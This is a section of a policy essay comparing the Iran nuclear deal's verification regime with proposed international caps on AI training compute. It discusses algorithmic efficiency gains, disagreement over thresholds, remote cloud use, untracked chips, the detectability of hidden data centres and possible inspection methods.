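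## Where the comparison between uranium and AI compute fails

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 SWU today, as it did in 2015. Physics sets that figure, so American negotiators could base a one-year breakout time on it and expect the calculation to remain valid. Nothing comparable sets how much compute a dangerous AI model needs.

### A fixed cap and a falling requirement

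Better centrifuges let Iran do the same separative work faster, whereas better algorithms reduce the work itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly:

1. They used scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability.
2. They assumed that capability (C) rises with the logarithm of training compute (F), so that C = k × ln F + b. Here k is the gain from using more compute and b is the quality of the training methods.
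3. They measured k in three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The average was 0.168.
4. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

If uranium behaved like this, enriching enough for one bomb would take only 25 separative work units (SWU) after three years, and the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed would do that work in two days.

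The sixfold figure is rough. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because estimates from the LLaMA model families differ. The two older families imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20, a figure they distrust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older estimate of 2 to 6, and the MIRI draft treaty used 3. The table applies several rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column assumes 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

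| Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, a 10^24 run matches a run today of | Compute then needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 7 days |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 days |

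At the sixfold rate, developers who obeyed the cap could by then train models that would take more than 200 times the cap's compute to train today. Someone with 16 chips could match today's capped models with a week of training, and the run would be too small for the MIRI draft to regulate.

Recent evidence from Anthropic supports this. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If the sixfold estimate is right, in a little over two and a half years developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP models while staying under a 10^24 FLOP cap.

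*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on compute checks, and for Plan A in particular. The 15,000 chips that Plan A might leave unaudited in a country with a million could complete a 10^26 run in about five months. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" may not include the strongest models, which he guessed had used several times more compute. He is probably right that the most dangerous abilities still take more compute than the headline figure, but his estimates also assume that new methods have recently cut the compute needed to about a third.

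A low cap might also stay effective for longer than the table implies. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale, but many methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A violator limited to small runs would miss most of that gain. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

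Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress.

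*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that some analysts want the European Union to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Raising it keeps the rules focused on the few largest developers. However, a treaty meant to preserve a breakout time would need the lower figure, and would have to keep reducing it to cover the same level of ability.

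### No agreed dangerous amount

The Iran negotiators could use the IAEA's figure of 25 kg to define what they were trying to keep out of reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and they share no such figure. Four set no compute threshold, and the other four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At a sixfold rate of progress per year, that thousandfold gap equals almost four years. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and his 2025 proposal set it at 10^27.

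A measure of capability would avoid the problem of falling compute needs, but nobody has a good one. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores are related to capability but are not the same thing. Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models do better on a coding test than expected from their overall scores on Ho and colleagues' scale, and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Two models with the same overall score could therefore pose different risks.

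Measuring how well a model learned in pretraining does not solve this either. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

The significant quantity was a convention, and governments could likewise agree on a set of tests and on which result counts as dangerous. Anthropic proposes something close to this, combining tests of a finished model's abilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators inside the companies. An imperfect threshold that every party accepted would be better than none. But inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium long before there was enough for a bomb, whereas a model must exist before anyone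 can test it. Testing at intervals during training would give some warning, though less than a stockpile report does.

### Copies and remote users

Iran gave up its low-enriched uranium when it shipped it to Russia in December 2015. A state that handed over a model's weights could keep a copy, and inspectors could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Limiting existing models is therefore like limiting know-how, which Iran kept after losing its uranium and many of its machines.

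Preventing the first copy from leaking is more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests securing data centres so well that weights cannot leave, then monitoring those data centres closely. This can work only for models that developers have kept private. Scher also warns that AI systems may soon do most AI research. Some of them could run on consumer hardware, where they would be much harder to find than human researchers.

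People can use chips located in another country. Iran could not have enriched uranium in a foreign plant without sending uranium there and bringing it back, but a company can rent chips abroad and receive the results over the internet. Ansari points out that export controls on chips do not by themselves stop a restricted buyer from doing this. Proposed US rules have also included limits on cloud services that would give such buyers equivalent computing power. Such rules would depend on who the remote user is as well as where the machine is.

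For billing, cloud companies already log how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what connections. Ansari reports that software trained on such data has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a job among several providers. A treaty could require providers to pool their records so that split jobs could be detected, but competing companies and governments would probably resist.

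### Twenty million chips in ordinary use

Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges before the deal, all at sites that inspectors visited. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to data from the research group Epoch AI cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden data centre with 1 percent of that million would have 10,000 chips.

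Any agreement to limit AI compute would have to begin with declarations covering millions of machines. States might leave some out, as Iran could have done with its centrifuge rotors, but the possible omission is much larger for AI.

AI chips also earn money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that computing serves paying customers. Iran lost no electricity when it removed centrifuges, but a comparable cut in chips would interrupt services that businesses use every day.

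Limiting what the chips are used for would cost much less. In an example by Larsen and Dean, an AI company cuts the share of its compute that goes to research on more capable AI from 66 to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The deal's 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling similarly let Iran run its centrifuges but not make weapons-grade uranium with them. Both limits can be reversed quickly, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as count them.

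### Binding the strongest states

Iran accepted limits partly because stronger states could lift sanctions or keep them in place. An agreement on AI compute would have to bind the United States and China, and no other country could offer either of them a comparable reward or threaten a comparable penalty. Finke assumes that such powers would face only minor material consequences for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Other proposals would let each side hold digital keys to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt development by withholding its key. This would make the agreement enforceable, but the infrastructure needed for such a system does not exist.

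Concern for its reputation did not keep the United States in the Iran deal. Finke accepts that states will want a way out and recommends a notice period of four months, about the time the fastest builder needed to complete a leading data centre. A state outside the agreement could catch up in that time, and the parties would want to be free to respond. Four months is a third of the Iran deal's breakout time, and other governments would have to both bargain and prepare for the agreement's collapse in that period.

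Equal limits would also discourage withdrawal more than the Iran deal did. The United States gave up none of its own nuclear programme in 2015. Leaving the deal freed it from its promise of sanctions relief, and Iran took years to rebuild most of its nuclear capacity in response. If one AI power left an agreement, its rival could resume development at once, so each would lose something by leaving, as long as the other was not too far behind to catch up. The American-Soviet arms treaties, which limited both sides, are a closer political precedent than the Iran deal.

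But equality makes inspection harder. American and Chinese inspectors would be entering data centres that held each other's most valuable commercial and military secrets, whereas the IAEA's staff did not come from a rival enrichment company. Even good inspection would not settle every dispute. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He adds that some questions are harder to settle by inspection, such as whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed.

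### A narrow supply chain and large buildings

In other respects, chips are easier to control than centrifuges. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but no country can secretly make leading AI chips today. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only three companies make that memory. Brundage argues that this concentration makes the supply of compute much easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain. Inspectors at a few factories could in principle record every new AI chip and track it to a registered data centre.

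Factory records would not reveal chips that buyers already had, so inspectors would still need to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how small a site can be before it becomes hard to spot:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts. It needs large cooling equipment, often on a building of only about 2,000 square metres, which is unusual enough to show up in satellite images.
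- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, though the sample was small and intelligence agencies may do better. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is near that threshold, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days at half its top speed. Satellites alone could therefore help enforce a cap of roughly 10^25 or higher, but not the MIRI draft's 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten add that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

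Falling compute needs hinder the search for hidden sites most. Each time the requirement falls, the sites become smaller and more ordinary buildings resemble them. Inspectors can still monitor chip factories and declared data centres when the threshold drops, because they already know where those chips are. Completing a 10^24 FLOP run in a month would take about 770 H100s today. After three years of sixfold annual gains, it would take four.

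### What inspectors could check now

Several studies since late 2024 have asked which parts of an AI agreement governments could verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and efficient training across scattered data centres. They conclude that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, and that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

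| What inspectors would check | When it would be ready | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of declared chips, through visits and cameras | Now, if governments admit inspectors | Scher and Thiergart |
| Customers' use of rented chips, from billing records | Now, with cooperative providers | Ansari |
| Undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Mostly now, unless someone hides them deliberately | Koopmanschap and Barten |
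| Data-centre computing in general | After about five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Operations counted inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Ansari |

Counting chips is the closest equivalent to counting centrifuges at Natanz. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify what the chips have done. A data centre records all its work, and inspectors rerun a sample of it in another data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors accept the records and check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a physical restriction that gives a group of, for example, 128 chips fast internal connections but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not train a large model efficiently with other groups. This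 probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and it does not require inspectors to read anyone's code.

Enforcing a low cap would require very accurate accounting. Larsen and Dean describe how companies could produce the audited compute reports that Lifland proposes, by logging every job and publishing totals about every two weeks. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could conceal about 9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for some ninety runs at the MIRI limit. Audits that accurate could support a cap on research's share of compute, where an error of a few percentage points matters less.

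Research is harder to check because much of it needs few chips. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher's list of 28 possible methods includes these, along with AI review of companies' code and permanent auditors inside companies, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has kept at power plants since 1978. Some of the methods are not ready to use. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would alone cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. That estimate is speculative, and it fits ordinary companies better than a secret government project.

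Ansari compares 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. He argues that such devices only have to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals and special paint did at Natanz, not withstand it. He still estimates that chips that count their own operations would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to require the devices in every new chip. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting the development work before any agreement exists, since domestic regulators could use many of the same tools.
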